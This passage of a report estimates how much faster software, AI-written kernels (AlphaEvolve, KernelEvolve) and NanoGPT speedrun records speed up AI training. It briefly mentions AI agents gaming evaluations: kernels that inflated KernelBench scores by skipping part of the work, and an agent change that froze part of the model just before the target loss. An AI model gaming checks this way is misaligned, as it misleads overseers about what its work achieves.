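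Computational Complexity's *Moore's Law of Code Optimization* (2015) objects that compilers get too little credit because hardware eventually absorbs some code optimisations. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips handle in hardware the group scaling factors that DeepSeek had handled in software.

### A matrix multiplication 53,000 times as fast

Charles Leiserson of MIT and his colleagues are known for an example that seems to contradict Proebsting. They take a short program that multiplies two large matrices and speed it up in steps, and in 2020 they used it in *Science* to argue that software still had enormous room for improvement. Slides from MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, give one set of timings for it:

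| Version | Seconds | Gain over the previous version | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | under 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8× | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1× | 0.014% |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5× | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 54.6 | 3.3× | 0.3% |
| Loops spread over several cores | 3.04 | 18× | 5.4% |
| Matrices divided into blocks that suit the cache | 1.30 | 2.3× | 12.6% |
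| Compiler uses vector instructions | 0.70 | 1.9× | 23.5% |
| Programmer chooses vector instructions by hand | 0.39 | 1.8× | 41.7% |

The last version is about 53,000 times as fast as the first. It also slightly beats Intel's own library, which takes 0.41 seconds.

Two of the steps, optimisation and vector instructions, were done by the compiler. Together they made the program 6.2 times faster, not far from the factor of 4 that Proebsting assumed for a typical program. The remaining factor of about 8,600 came from changing the language and rewriting the program for the machine's cores and cache. The two results are therefore compatible. A general compiler has to preserve what the programmer wrote, which limits how much it can improve the program, whereas a person who knows the task and the chip can reorganise the whole calculation.

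The speed gained from a rewrite depends on how slow the original code is. Moving from Python to Intel's library makes the code 51,000 times as fast. A programmer who already uses that library can gain only about 5% by switching to the hand-written version. Even perfect software could be at most 2.5 times as fast as the library, because the library already runs at 40% of the processor's peak.

Large training runs mostly reach between 20% and 50% utilisation. An early version of JAX on the GB300 reached much less, about 2% of the chip's 8-bit peak. Capsule networks in 2019 and the MI300X's worst attention kernel in 2024 also ran far below their hardware's peak.

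### The yearly gain beside the growth of compute

A reasonable estimate is that well-maintained software speeds up training on an unchanged Nvidia chip by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 a year. Training on the A100 sped up by an average factor of 1.34 a year over the chip's first two years, with individual tests between 1.08 and 1.64. On the H100, GPT-3 training sped up by a factor of about 1.2 a year over 17 months. Nvidia's Dave Salvator told VentureBeat that software typically adds a factor of 2 to 2.5 over a product's life, which is 1.3 to 1.6 a year if that life is two to three years.

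Gains in serving are often larger and less regular. The GB300's results improved by factors of 1.21 to 2.77 in about six months, and AMD's MI355X doubled its output on one model in less than two months.

| Source | Gain per year | Months of compute growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| General compilers, by Proebsting's law | 1.04× | 0.3 |
| Training software on an unchanged chip, low | 1.2× | 1.4 |
| Training software on an unchanged chip, high | 1.6× | 3.5 |
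| Training compute for frontier models | 5× | 12 |

Dally (2024) gives a slower growth rate for training compute, 3.8 times a year since 2012. At that rate, the range for training software becomes 1.6 to 4.2 months.

These yearly gains do not simply multiply from one chip to the next. Some of the work carries over, such as packing short texts together, but some kernels must be rewritten, as FlashAttention was for every generation. The gains are already included in the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, because training compute counts the operations a run performs, and faster software lets a run perform more of them in the same time. If software had not improved, and chips, budgets and the length of runs had grown as they did, training compute would have grown roughly 3 to 4 times a year instead of 5.

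## The NanoGPT speedrun: separating kernel gains from better algorithms

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that Keller Jordan has run since 2024, contestants train a small language model to a fixed quality on eight H100s as fast as they can. They can change the software, the model and the training method, and each record comes with its code. MLPerf's training tests prescribe the model, so they cannot show how faster software compares with better models and training methods.

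### Rules and records

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) sets a target loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. A model with that loss gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 3.8%. Contestants may change the model, the kernels, the batch size and the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights during training), but not the stream of text. Because results vary between runs, they must submit enough runs to show that the mean loss meets the target.

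The speedrun started from a 45-minute run in May 2024 by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had reproduced GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. By the end of January 2025 the record was just under 3 minutes, and in March 2026 it was 86 seconds. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the later records down to 39.9 seconds and presents a run of 6.7 seconds, published on 28 October 2026.

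### Shallow changes and borrowed ideas

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classified the 77 records up to March 2026. In that time 36 contributors had made training 31 times as fast. With help from an AI coding tool, METR rated how hard each idea was to find:

| Depth | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Uses a library or tunes a setting | Upgrading PyTorch |
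| Moderate | Adapts a known method with some expertise | Growing the batch size in stages |
| Deep | New idea, or a surprising use of one from elsewhere | Extra embeddings for pairs of tokens |
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | The Muon optimiser |

Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times as fast. If the factors multiply, the deeper ideas contributed only a further factor of 1.5.

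METR also recorded where each idea came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, substantially adapted ideas by 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest by 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invented idea, compared with about a third of the next 57.

The early records therefore came mostly from updating a 2019 model. The kernels had much less room for improvement. Karpathy's run processed 10 billion tokens in 45 minutes. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 35% of the H100s' peak speed, so perfect kernels could have made the run at most 2.9 times as fast.

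### Dividing the speedup

Speedups multiply, so logarithms are the natural way to divide them. The first improvement, from 45 to 31.4 minutes, was a factor of 1.43. The logarithm of 1.43 is about 10% of the logarithm of 41, the combined speedup of the 90 improvements that took the record to 67.6 seconds. (Stricter timing and a newer PyTorch added 4.8 seconds along the way, which this total leaves out.)

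The table below groups those 90 improvements using the one-line descriptions in Jordan's and Brunborg's lists. The kernel group includes software upgrades and faster communication between the GPUs. An improvement is "mixed" if its description names changes from more than one group.

| Type of change | Records | Combined speedup | Share of the logarithm | Months of compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
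| Architecture, optimiser and training schedule | 43 | 6.5× | 50% | 14 |
| Kernels, number precision and communication | 28 | 1.7× | 14% | 4 |
| Data handling | 0 | – | 0% | 0 |
| Mixed | 19 | 3.7× | 35% | 10 |

The mixed records make the share of the speedup due to kernels and related changes very uncertain. It is 14% if none of the gains from mixed records are counted, 50% if all of them are, and 32% if half are. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives a contributor's rough estimates for 16 changes made in mid-2025. Engineering accounts for 9 of the 28 seconds saved, which is also about a third.

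Kernels became more important over time. Records that changed only kernels, precision or communication provided 10% of the speedup up to January 2025 and 25% afterward, perhaps because contestants had already used the best published architectural ideas.

Gundlach (2026) estimates a much smaller contribution from software in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. Gundlach used AI tools to estimate how many operations each record needed, and found that everything except the reduction in operations had made training only about 1.1 times as fast. Jordan's figures support this for the first eight months. The 3-minute run of early 2025 needed 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, but the GPUs' processing speed had risen only from 3.7 million to 4.1 million tokens a second.

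The two results are probably compatible. New layers and a more complicated optimiser slow down each step, and kernel work recovers that time. The factor of 1.7 counts all the time kernel work saved, while Gundlach's 1.1 is the speedup that remained after the slowdowns.

The rules fix the text, so data handling could contribute little at first. Four of the mixed records changed how the program loads or arranges text, and together they made training at most 7% faster. The last two runs are different. The 39.9-second record made training 1.7 times as fast by combining several changes, including a new optimiser, fewer layers, more 8-bit arithmetic and a large table of short token sequences.

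Brunborg then made training six times as fast by using the server's idle CPUs. The CPUs build a table from 37 billion tokens of text, recording which tokens followed each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages from *Moby-Dick* and other texts that appear only a few times in that collection, the hints cut the loss from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2.

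Including both runs raises data handling's share of the whole speedup from zero to 30% and lowers the kernel-only records' share to 9%. The hints would probably help a frontier model less, because its trillions of training tokens contain more such passages.

### Muon and the kernel that sped it up

Muon, an optimiser that contestants introduced in October 2024, cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a gain equal to 1.7 months of compute growth. At each training step, an optimiser computes an update for every weight matrix. The update is usually much stronger in a few directions than in the rest. Muon makes these strengths, called singular values, nearly equal, so the model also learns from the weaker directions.

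The textbook way to do this is a singular value decomposition, which computes every direction and its strength. According to Jordan, that would have made Muon too slow to be useful. Muon instead scales the update matrix $X$ so that no strength exceeds 1, and then applies this formula five times:

$$X \leftarrow 3.4445\,X - 4.7750\,(XX^\top)X + 2.0315\,(XX^\top)^2X$$

This changes each strength $s$ to $3.4445s - 4.7750s^3 + 2.0315s^5$ without ever computing the directions. Two strengths that start a factor of ten apart develop as follows:

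| Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 1.11 | 0.71 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.72 | 1.09 | 0.70 |

The values never settle at exactly 1, but Jordan found that this hardly matters. The method consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications, which tensor cores do quickly, and it works in 16-bit numbers.

Even so, Muon's computation was slow at first. Two weeks after its introduction, contestants divided this computation among the eight GPUs instead of having each GPU repeat all of it. This cut the record from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes, so the repeated work had been taking at least 14% of the time. Jordan later put Muon's overhead at less than 2% of the running time.

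In 2025, contestants set a record with a Triton kernel that reduced that overhead further. The products $XX^\top$ and $(XX^\top)^2$ are symmetric, so the entry in row 3, column 5 equals the one in row 5, column 3. A general matrix multiplication computes both, but the new kernel computes one half of the matrix and copies it to the other. Each round of Muon has three large multiplications, two of which have symmetric results, so for square matrices the kernel avoids up to a third of the arithmetic.

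The kernel and a change to one matrix's memory layout together cut the record from 171.8 to 169 seconds. In a list of the changes, the contributor attributes about 1 second of the saving to the kernel. That implies Muon's rounds had been taking around 3 seconds, or just under 2% of the run, which agrees with Jordan's figure. The saved second is equivalent to little more than a day of compute growth, and an infinitely fast kernel would have been equivalent to about four days.

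### Algorithms that depend on kernels

The symmetric kernel would have been useless without Muon, and Muon helped much less before contestants spread its work over the GPUs. Crediting each record to either algorithms or kernels hides how they depend on each other. Record 12 also depended on both. It cut the time by 30% by replacing full attention over 1,024 tokens with a sparser pattern over 64,000, using a kernel generated by FlexAttention. METR counts the record as shallow because the contestant mostly adopted an existing tool, but without that tool the pattern would probably have been too slow to use.

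A record from May 2026 shows how much a seemingly cheap operation can cost. djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, describes a change to attention by three Yale students. The output $y$ of attention for a token partly repeats the token's own value vector $v$, which the model already has. The change removes some of this repetition:

$$y \leftarrow y - \tanh(\alpha)\,(y\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v \qquad\qquad \hat v = v/\lVert v\rVert$$

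Each attention head learns its own $\alpha$, starting from zero. The model then learned slightly more per step, so the students could shorten training from 1,440 scheduled steps to 1,410. These are their averages over ten runs on eight H200s:

| Version | Time | Loss | Met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous record, 1,440 steps | 80.40 s | 3.2794 | yes |
| Previous record, 1,410 steps | 78.76 s | 3.2832 | no |
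| New attention, 1,410 steps | 79.85 s | 3.2787 | yes |

Removing 30 steps saved 1.64 seconds, but the extra operations added back 1.09 seconds, or two-thirds of the saving. These operations involve little arithmetic and no new matrix multiplication, so most of that added time was probably spent moving data. A later record saved another 0.3 seconds by rearranging the formula without changing its result.

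Other ideas failed because of the software. The students tried training on shorter texts first, which should have saved about 3 seconds. But torch.compile had to run again each time the length changed, and this took longer than the shorter texts saved. Compilation or kernel overhead cancelled the gains in five of their experiments. This is better evidence than capsule networks provide that software can determine whether an idea succeeds, because the students measured each gain and the overhead that cancelled it. The ideas were small, though, and a few extra compilations would add little to a run of several weeks.

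### What AI agents have contributed

METR found four records among the 77 that credit an AI agent alongside a human.

| AI system | Change | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Hiverge | Distributed training and skip connections | 1.2% |
| Locus | Fused kernel for the loss | 0.9% |
| Aster | Memory access in kernels | 0.5% |
| Station | Learning rate and shorter texts early on | 1.3% |

Together they made training 4% faster, a gain equal to nine days of compute growth. Station also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the attention settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four as deep, but many human records from the same period were no deeper. Nobody knows how much the people involved guided the agents or how many attempts failed.

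In July 2026, METR (2026) compared what humans and agents spend to speed up training. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their records, which together cut training time by 9.8%, took 142 hours of work. METR settled on an estimate of 16 hours for each 1% reduction, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. That cost had stayed roughly constant since early 2025. One of the contributors said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Most of the time went into ideas that failed, and each contributor had spent only $3,000–4,000 on GPUs for all their records.

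METR then ran six AI models on the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 each for the model and its experiments. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no improvement distinguishable from noise. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. If these two spent their full budgets, each 1% cost $6,700 to $10,000, several times what it cost with humans. The agents were better value at smaller budgets. METR uses the term "expenditure horizon" for the budget at which an agent and humans achieve the same improvement, and estimates it at $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5.

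These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. The horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if people need only $1,000 for each 1%, and rises to $14,400 if they need $10,000. Experiments made up 70–90% of the agents' costs, partly because METR gave the agents 32 GPUs to use continuously.

The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Most of these changes adjusted settings. The maintainer's favourite was a systems change, GPT-5.5's faster data loader, which saved about 0.4%. One rejected change froze part of the model just before it reached the target loss.

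Newer models do much better, at least on a related task. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs by 18 models on the speedrun's optimiser track, which counts training steps instead of time, so faster kernels don't help. Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8 and 8% for GPT-5.5. Each run used eight H200s for up to eight days, according to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. In an earlier experiment, Prime Intellect found that agents were very good at tuning and combining methods but depended on human records for new ideas.

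On the main track, BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports that a system from the company Recursive cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. This 2.8% reduction is about as large as the reduction from a good human record at that stage.

### How far this carries to frontier training

The contest's conditions are unusual, and most of them make software seem less important than it is in a frontier run. Each run uses a single server, so no data travels between machines. Three records improved how the eight GPUs combine their results, but together they saved only 1.6%. In DeepSeek-V3's training, communication took about as long as computation. The contest's runs also last only a few minutes, so they avoid most of the breakdowns that slowed Reflection's training.

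The chip has also stayed the same since 2024, so the contest leaves out the work of adapting software to new chips and larger clusters. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that just keeping utilisation from falling through such changes takes a lot of effort.

Speedrun times understate how long an experiment takes, because the clock starts only after the program has compiled and warmed up its kernels. In early 2025, the first compilation took about 5 minutes and the training run took 3, so a researcher who kept changing the model could spend more time waiting for the compiler than for training.

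Jordan banned a compiler setting that added 25 minutes of searching for faster kernels and shortened the run by about 3 seconds. In a 60-day run, the same percentage reduction would save a day, and the 25 minutes of compiling would not matter.

The algorithmic gains may shrink on larger models. Jordan scaled the October 2024 version up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on a reasoning test for $233. Karpathy's version cost $576, or 2.5 times as much. On the small model, Jordan's code was 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as Karpathy's. Gundlach says the biggest algorithmic gains of the past decade came from changes whose benefits grow with scale, and sees no clear example of such a change among the speedrun's records.

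Some of the ideas have nevertheless spread beyond the contest. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese language models, were trained with Muon. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that improvements to his nanochat project, many of them from the speedrun, let him train a model for about $73 that outperforms the largest GPT-2, which cost OpenAI roughly $43,000 to train in 2019.

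## AlphaEvolve and KernelEvolve: AI-written kernels in company use

The AI agents in the speedrun worked on code that dozens of people had already tuned, and most of the agents gained a per cent or two. Google and Meta have used similar agents on the kernels they run every day. The results range from 1% less training time for Gemini, Google's main language model, to over 60% more output from one of Meta's advertising models. Both companies also report that the agents did weeks or months of engineering work in hours or days.

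### How AlphaEvolve searches for better code

To use AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs, an engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that then runs without further help:

1. The system picks an earlier version from a database, adds a few other good versions as inspiration, and puts them all into a prompt with their scores.
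2. A language model proposes edits. Google used two Gemini 2.0 models, a fast one for most proposals and a stronger one for occasional better ones.
3. Automatic tests run and score the edited program, starting with small, cheap tests so that bad versions drop out early.
4. The new version goes into the database with its score and can seed later rounds.

The database keeps a variety of programs, not just the highest scorers, because a slower version may contain an idea that is useful later. A search usually needs thousands of proposals, and testing a single one can take around 100 hours of computing. Tensor Comprehensions also evolved kernels in 2018, but it could only recombine settings, while a language model can rewrite the code.

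The loop works only if a program can grade the results. Kernels suit it well because a program can check a new kernel's output against the existing kernel's and easily measure its running time.

### What 1% of Gemini's training time implies

Google's best-documented result concerns a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini on TPUs. The kernel splits large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and the other operations fused into the kernel. Engineers could either search for the best size for each shape, which interrupted researchers whenever they changed a model, or write a rule that picks a size for any shape, which was slow and difficult.

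AlphaEvolve improved the rule for choosing the kernel's tile sizes. It changed only those sizes, not the arithmetic, so it could not make the kernel's results wrong. Google collected matrix shapes from real use, ran the search on half of them and tested the new rule on the other half. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the experts' rule, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

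These two figures reveal how much of the training time the kernel took. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast saves 18.7% of its own time, so by Amdahl's ratio

$$s = \frac{0.01}{1 - 1/1.23} = 5.3\%$$

If "23% faster" instead means that the kernel's running time fell by 23%, its share of the training run is 4.3%. Matrix multiplication as a whole takes far more than that, so this kernel probably handles only some of Gemini's multiplications.

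A 1% saving equals 2.3 days of compute growth. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have equaled only 10 to 12 days. On a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars, a 1% saving easily pays for the search, but it hardly changes when Google can train its next model.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a FlashAttention kernel for one widely used model that Google serves on GPUs. It edited code that the XLA compiler had already produced and optimised, which engineers rarely touch by hand. Novikov and colleagues report a 32% speedup, while Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports "up to" 32.5%. The code that prepares the kernel's inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster. Tests on random inputs checked each edit, and human experts then confirmed the final version was correct for every possible input. Google gave no figure for the whole model. If attention took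 a tenth of the model's running time, the faster kernel would cut the total by 2.4%, equivalent to five to six days of compute growth.

AlphaEvolve also produced an early result unrelated to kernels, a short formula for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. With it, fewer machines run out of memory or processor capacity while the other is still free, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. The gain equals only 1.6 days of compute growth, but it applies to all of Google's machines.

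### Google's update in 2026

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing TPUs. The system's first contribution to chip design had been modest: it removed unnecessary bits from a matrix-multiplication circuit, a saving that Google's later design tools also found independently. In the update, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit that went into the next generation of TPUs, but the company did not say how much faster the circuit is or how much power it saves.

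AlphaEvolve also found better rules for what a cache should discard in two days, work that had previously taken people months. Its suggestions for new compiler strategies cut the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%, though this does not imply that the software runs faster.

Some of Google's customers gained much more than Google did. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers, a gain equal to 5.2 months of compute growth. Schrödinger, which makes software for chemists, sped up the training and use of its models of atomic forces about fourfold, equal to ten months of growth. Both companies' code had probably been tuned far less than Gemini's. Klarna's model also became more accurate, so AlphaEvolve must have changed more than the model's kernels.

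### Why Meta needs thousands of kernels

Meta runs its models on GPUs from Nvidia and AMD and on its own accelerator, MTIA. Each type of chip needs its own tuned kernels. Meta's engineers estimate in *KernelEvolve* (2025) that an expert needs two to eight weeks to write a good kernel for one type of chip.

Libraries such as cuBLAS cover ordinary matrix multiplications, but Meta's advertising models also use more than 200 operations just to prepare data, such as sorting numbers into ranges or shortening a user's history. Supporting 200 operations on chips from three makers requires 600 kernels, and one engineer would need 23 to 92 years to write them at two to eight weeks each. New hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months. Many of these operations are simple and surely take less time, but Meta has over 1,500 advertising models, and new designs keep adding operations.

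A missing kernel can be worse than a slow one. If MTIA lacks a kernel for one of the preparation steps, Meta has to run the preparation on separate servers with ordinary processors. For one model in commercial use, this added 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay. The slowest 1% of requests then took at least 97 milliseconds, just under Meta's limit of 100. Missing kernels can also delay a model's launch.

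### How KernelEvolve writes and checks a kernel

KernelEvolve, Meta's agent for writing kernels, starts from an operation, a chip and a performance goal. It builds a tree of versions by rewriting earlier ones, and chooses at each step which version to develop further. Language models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and one of Meta's own, write the code, mostly in Triton.

A kernel's score is the running time of the operation in compiled PyTorch divided by the kernel's running time. The system compares the kernel's output with PyTorch's on inputs of several sizes, and a version scores zero if it crashes or its output differs by more than a small rounding error. Its rules also forbid kernels that merely call an existing library. The system then uses profiling tools to find why a version is slow, for example because it waits for memory, and adds that diagnosis to the next prompt.

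KernelEvolve gives the language model relevant pages from a collection of more than 100 documents about the target chips. These pages matter most for MTIA, because public language models were not trained on code for it. Without them, the models write GPU code, which fails to compile on MTIA or gives wrong results.

One of Meta's examples is a one-dimensional convolution, which slides a filter along a user's history of events. PyTorch runs it on an H100 as five kernels, three of which only rearrange data. After 300 steps, KernelEvolve had found a version with two kernels and none of that rearranging. Meta compared this version with plain PyTorch and with a common workaround, which treats the data as an image so that the vendor's best-tuned convolution can handle it.

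| Chip | Speedup over plain PyTorch | Speedup over the workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 1.77× | 1.35× |
| Nvidia H100 | 2.30× | 1.62× |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75× | 1.25× |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54× | 1.06× |
| MTIA v3 | 6.54× | 4.71× |

The workaround is the fairer baseline, since a competent engineer would already be using it. The gain over the workaround was by far the largest on MTIA, which has the least mature libraries.

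The kernel is fast only for the array sizes Meta tuned it for. On a much larger array of 32-bit numbers, it took two and a half times as long as the workaround. Meta therefore keeps the standard libraries installed and uses a generated kernel only for sizes where it is faster.

Meta's engineering blog post *KernelEvolve* (2026) reports that generated kernels raised the overall training speed of an advertising model on MTIA by over 25%. They also let Andromeda, another advertising model, handle over 60% more requests on Nvidia GPUs, even though it already used torch.compile and Nvidia's libraries. By Amdahl's ratio, the replaced code must have taken at least 20% of the running time in the first case and 38% in the second. These models contain many unusual operations that no vendor has tuned, so new kernels can affect much more of their running time than the 4–5% in Gemini's case.

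### Results from other companies

Together AI, a cloud company that serves open models, released an agent called Together Compiler on 4 November 2026. *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agent enabled AMD's MI355X to produce up to 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU. This figure is a maximum from the vendor's own benchmark. The MI355X also had a lot of room for improvement, as its 4.9-fold gain on Qwen3.5 in the spring showed.

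LinkedIn built agents that write Triton kernels and fit them into existing models. ZenML (2026), which collects case studies of language models in business, reports that the generated kernels and torch.compile together cut GPU-hours by 64.7% on some of LinkedIn's training jobs. Switching on torch.compile would have achieved part of that saving without any AI.

| Company and task | Reported gain | Share of running time affected | Months of compute growth |
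|---|---|---|---|
| Google, training Gemini | 1% less time | 4–5% | 0.07 |
| Meta, training an advertising model on MTIA | over 1.25× | at least 20% | 1.7 |
| Meta, running Andromeda on Nvidia GPUs | over 1.6× | at least 38% | 3.5 |
| LinkedIn, training jobs | 64.7% fewer GPU-hours | at least 65% | 7.8 |
| Together AI, serving on the MI355X | up to 3.7× | at least 73% | up to 9.8 |

Only the first row is about training a frontier model, so the months in the other rows show only the size of each gain.

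The agent in AMD's *GEAK v4* can look for bottlenecks in a running serving program to speed up the whole program, instead of improving whichever kernel an engineer gives it.

### Do companies publish only their best cases?

The published speedups certainly favour the AI-written kernels, and Meta's paper contains enough detail to show by how much. Its overview lists a 9.8-fold speedup for an operation that cuts users' histories to a maximum length, but that figure comes from a test in which no history needed cutting. When the kernel had to cut something from several features at once, it was 1.4 to 2 times as fast as PyTorch, and in commercial use it was twice as fast. Another table gives a speedup of 1.0 for a case in which the new kernel took 0.313 milliseconds and PyTorch took 0.148, presumably because Meta would use PyTorch there.

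The overview also lists a 4.1-times speedup for an operation that looks up identification numbers. Meta measured this on an older MTIA chip with very large batches. On the newer chip, the speedup was at most 1.36 times, and with the largest batches the new kernel was slower than PyTorch.

Averages over many tasks are harder to cherry-pick. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, let a group of agents work for three weeks on 235 kernel problems for Nvidia's Blackwell chips and reports a geometric mean speedup of 38%. That is also a vendor's figure, and it depends on how well tuned the starting kernels were. But it is much closer to Google's 23% than to Meta's largest speedup of 17 times, and a typical gain of 20–40% on a single kernel seems believable. Basic operations may not gain at all. Meta published the whole search for six of them, and the best kernel for addition reached only 0.7 times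 the speed of compiled PyTorch.

If saving 1% of Gemini's training time was Google's best case in 2025, the typical effect on frontier training was even smaller. Selection bias is a bigger problem for estimating how often these agents fail, because companies rarely describe the searches they abandoned.

The estimates of saved time are the least reliable. Nobody had engineers do the same job by hand for comparison, so "weeks" and "months" are guesses at how long it would have taken them. For the Gemini kernel, Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve replaced "several months" of engineering, but Google put it at weeks when it announced the same result.

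### Faster code or freed engineers

AI-written kernels can speed up research by running faster, so the same chips do more work, and by being ready sooner, which also frees the engineers who would have written them. The second benefit is probably larger, though mainly where no good kernel exists yet.

Improving an already well-tuned kernel sooner saves little training time. If AlphaEvolve produced the Gemini kernel three months sooner than engineers would have, Google saved 1% of three months' training, or less than a day. The engineers' time may have been worth more, depending on what they did instead.

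Agents could save more time on a new chip, because many of its kernels are slow or missing at first. If agents had halved the wait for mature software on AMD's MI300X, they would have saved an early buyer about half of the five or six months of work lost to that wait, compared with the 2.3 days saved by the faster Gemini kernel. Agents that only write kernels would have saved less, because some of AMD's faults were outside its kernels.

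Unusual research ideas stand to gain the most. If each idea needs a new kernel for a fair test, and each kernel takes two to eight weeks to write, a researcher can test at most 6 to 26 ideas a year. If a usable kernel took a day, training time or the supply of ideas would become the limit. Many of these kernels would never be written without AI. In an account published by ADRS (2025), a Berkeley research project, engineers at the software company Datadog explain that the skills are rare and that tuning kernels for niche uses often costs more than it saves.

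The evidence for this argument is indirect, because no company has published how many ideas its researchers tested before and after getting such a tool. Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) reports five times the engineering output from a wider system that also plans and runs experiments. That is Meta's own measure, and it does not isolate the effect of kernels.

People also still have to describe the task and check the result. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they spent many months learning to specify their problems so that the system produced valid solutions. Kernels are easier to specify, because the old code defines the correct output, but checking them is still slow. Databricks' *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) warns that drafting a kernel is easier than establishing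 that it can be trusted, and Together AI requires an engineer to approve every change before customers' requests run on it. If approval takes a week, an agent that writes a kernel in an afternoon saves about seven weeks on an eight-week job but only about one on a two-week job.

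## KernelBench and later tests of AI-written kernels

Companies choose which of their AI-written kernels to publish, so their results are weak evidence of how often such kernels fail. Benchmarks are better evidence because every model attempts the same tasks and failures count. When the best-known one, KernelBench, appeared in February 2025, models rarely beat PyTorch. Scores have since risen a great deal, but some of the high ones came from kernels that skipped part of the work or were compared with a slow baseline. Even a real speedup matters little if the operation takes up only a small part of a model's running time.

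### How KernelBench scores a kernel

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 tasks in three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication or a softmax. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, which a good programmer would fuse. Level 3 has 50 whole models, including AlexNet, an image network from 2012. In each task, the AI receives working PyTorch code, chooses which operations to replace, and has to return a faster version with the same output.

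A program then runs both versions on five sets of random inputs. If the outputs agree within a small tolerance, the new version counts as correct, and the program times both. The main score is

$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{\text{tasks with a correct version more than } p \text{ times as fast as PyTorch}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

With $p=0$ this is the share of correct answers, and with $p=1$ it is the share that also beat PyTorch. These are some of the first $\text{fast}_1$ scores, measured against plain PyTorch on an Nvidia L40S:

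| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 10% | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12% | 36% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, ten rounds with error messages and profiles | 43% | 72% | 18% |

Many of the kernels failed to run or gave wrong results. The models had probably seen few examples of CUDA code, since it makes up only 0.073% of one popular collection of training code. Ouyang and colleagues found no kernel that used tensor cores successfully, and without them it was almost impossible to compete on large matrix multiplications. The best kernels exploited something special about the task. One task multiplied a matrix by another that was zero everywhere except on the diagonal. PyTorch did the full multiplication, while the AI's kernel just scaled each row and ran 13 times as fast.

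The low scores partly reflected how little effort went into each task in the first tests. In METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), published the same month, models had up to 300 attempts per task, with eight running in parallel and new attempts building on the best earlier ones. METR also removed 45 flawed tasks and added 14 from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. With this setup, the best kernels from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 were on average 1.81 times as fast as the original code, compared with 1.05 times in the first tests. Adding the newly released o3-mini raised the average to 2.01.

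METR recorded a speedup of 1.0 for any task where every attempt was slower than PyTorch, since a user would keep the old code. It also estimated how long a user would have to run the finished code to recover the cost of the search. With o3-mini, this averaged 27 hours on an H100, far less than the time needed to recover the cost of a human kernel engineer.

However, the starting code was simple PyTorch, and all tasks ran on one GPU without any training. METR estimated that a frontier laboratory spends about five engineer-years speeding up inference for each model design. METR's agents failed when asked to adapt FlashAttention-2 to new constraints.

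Correctness soon became a smaller obstacle. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* describes a later system that produced correct kernels for all 250 tasks, where "correct" meant only that a kernel had passed KernelBench's check.

### Kernels that skipped the work

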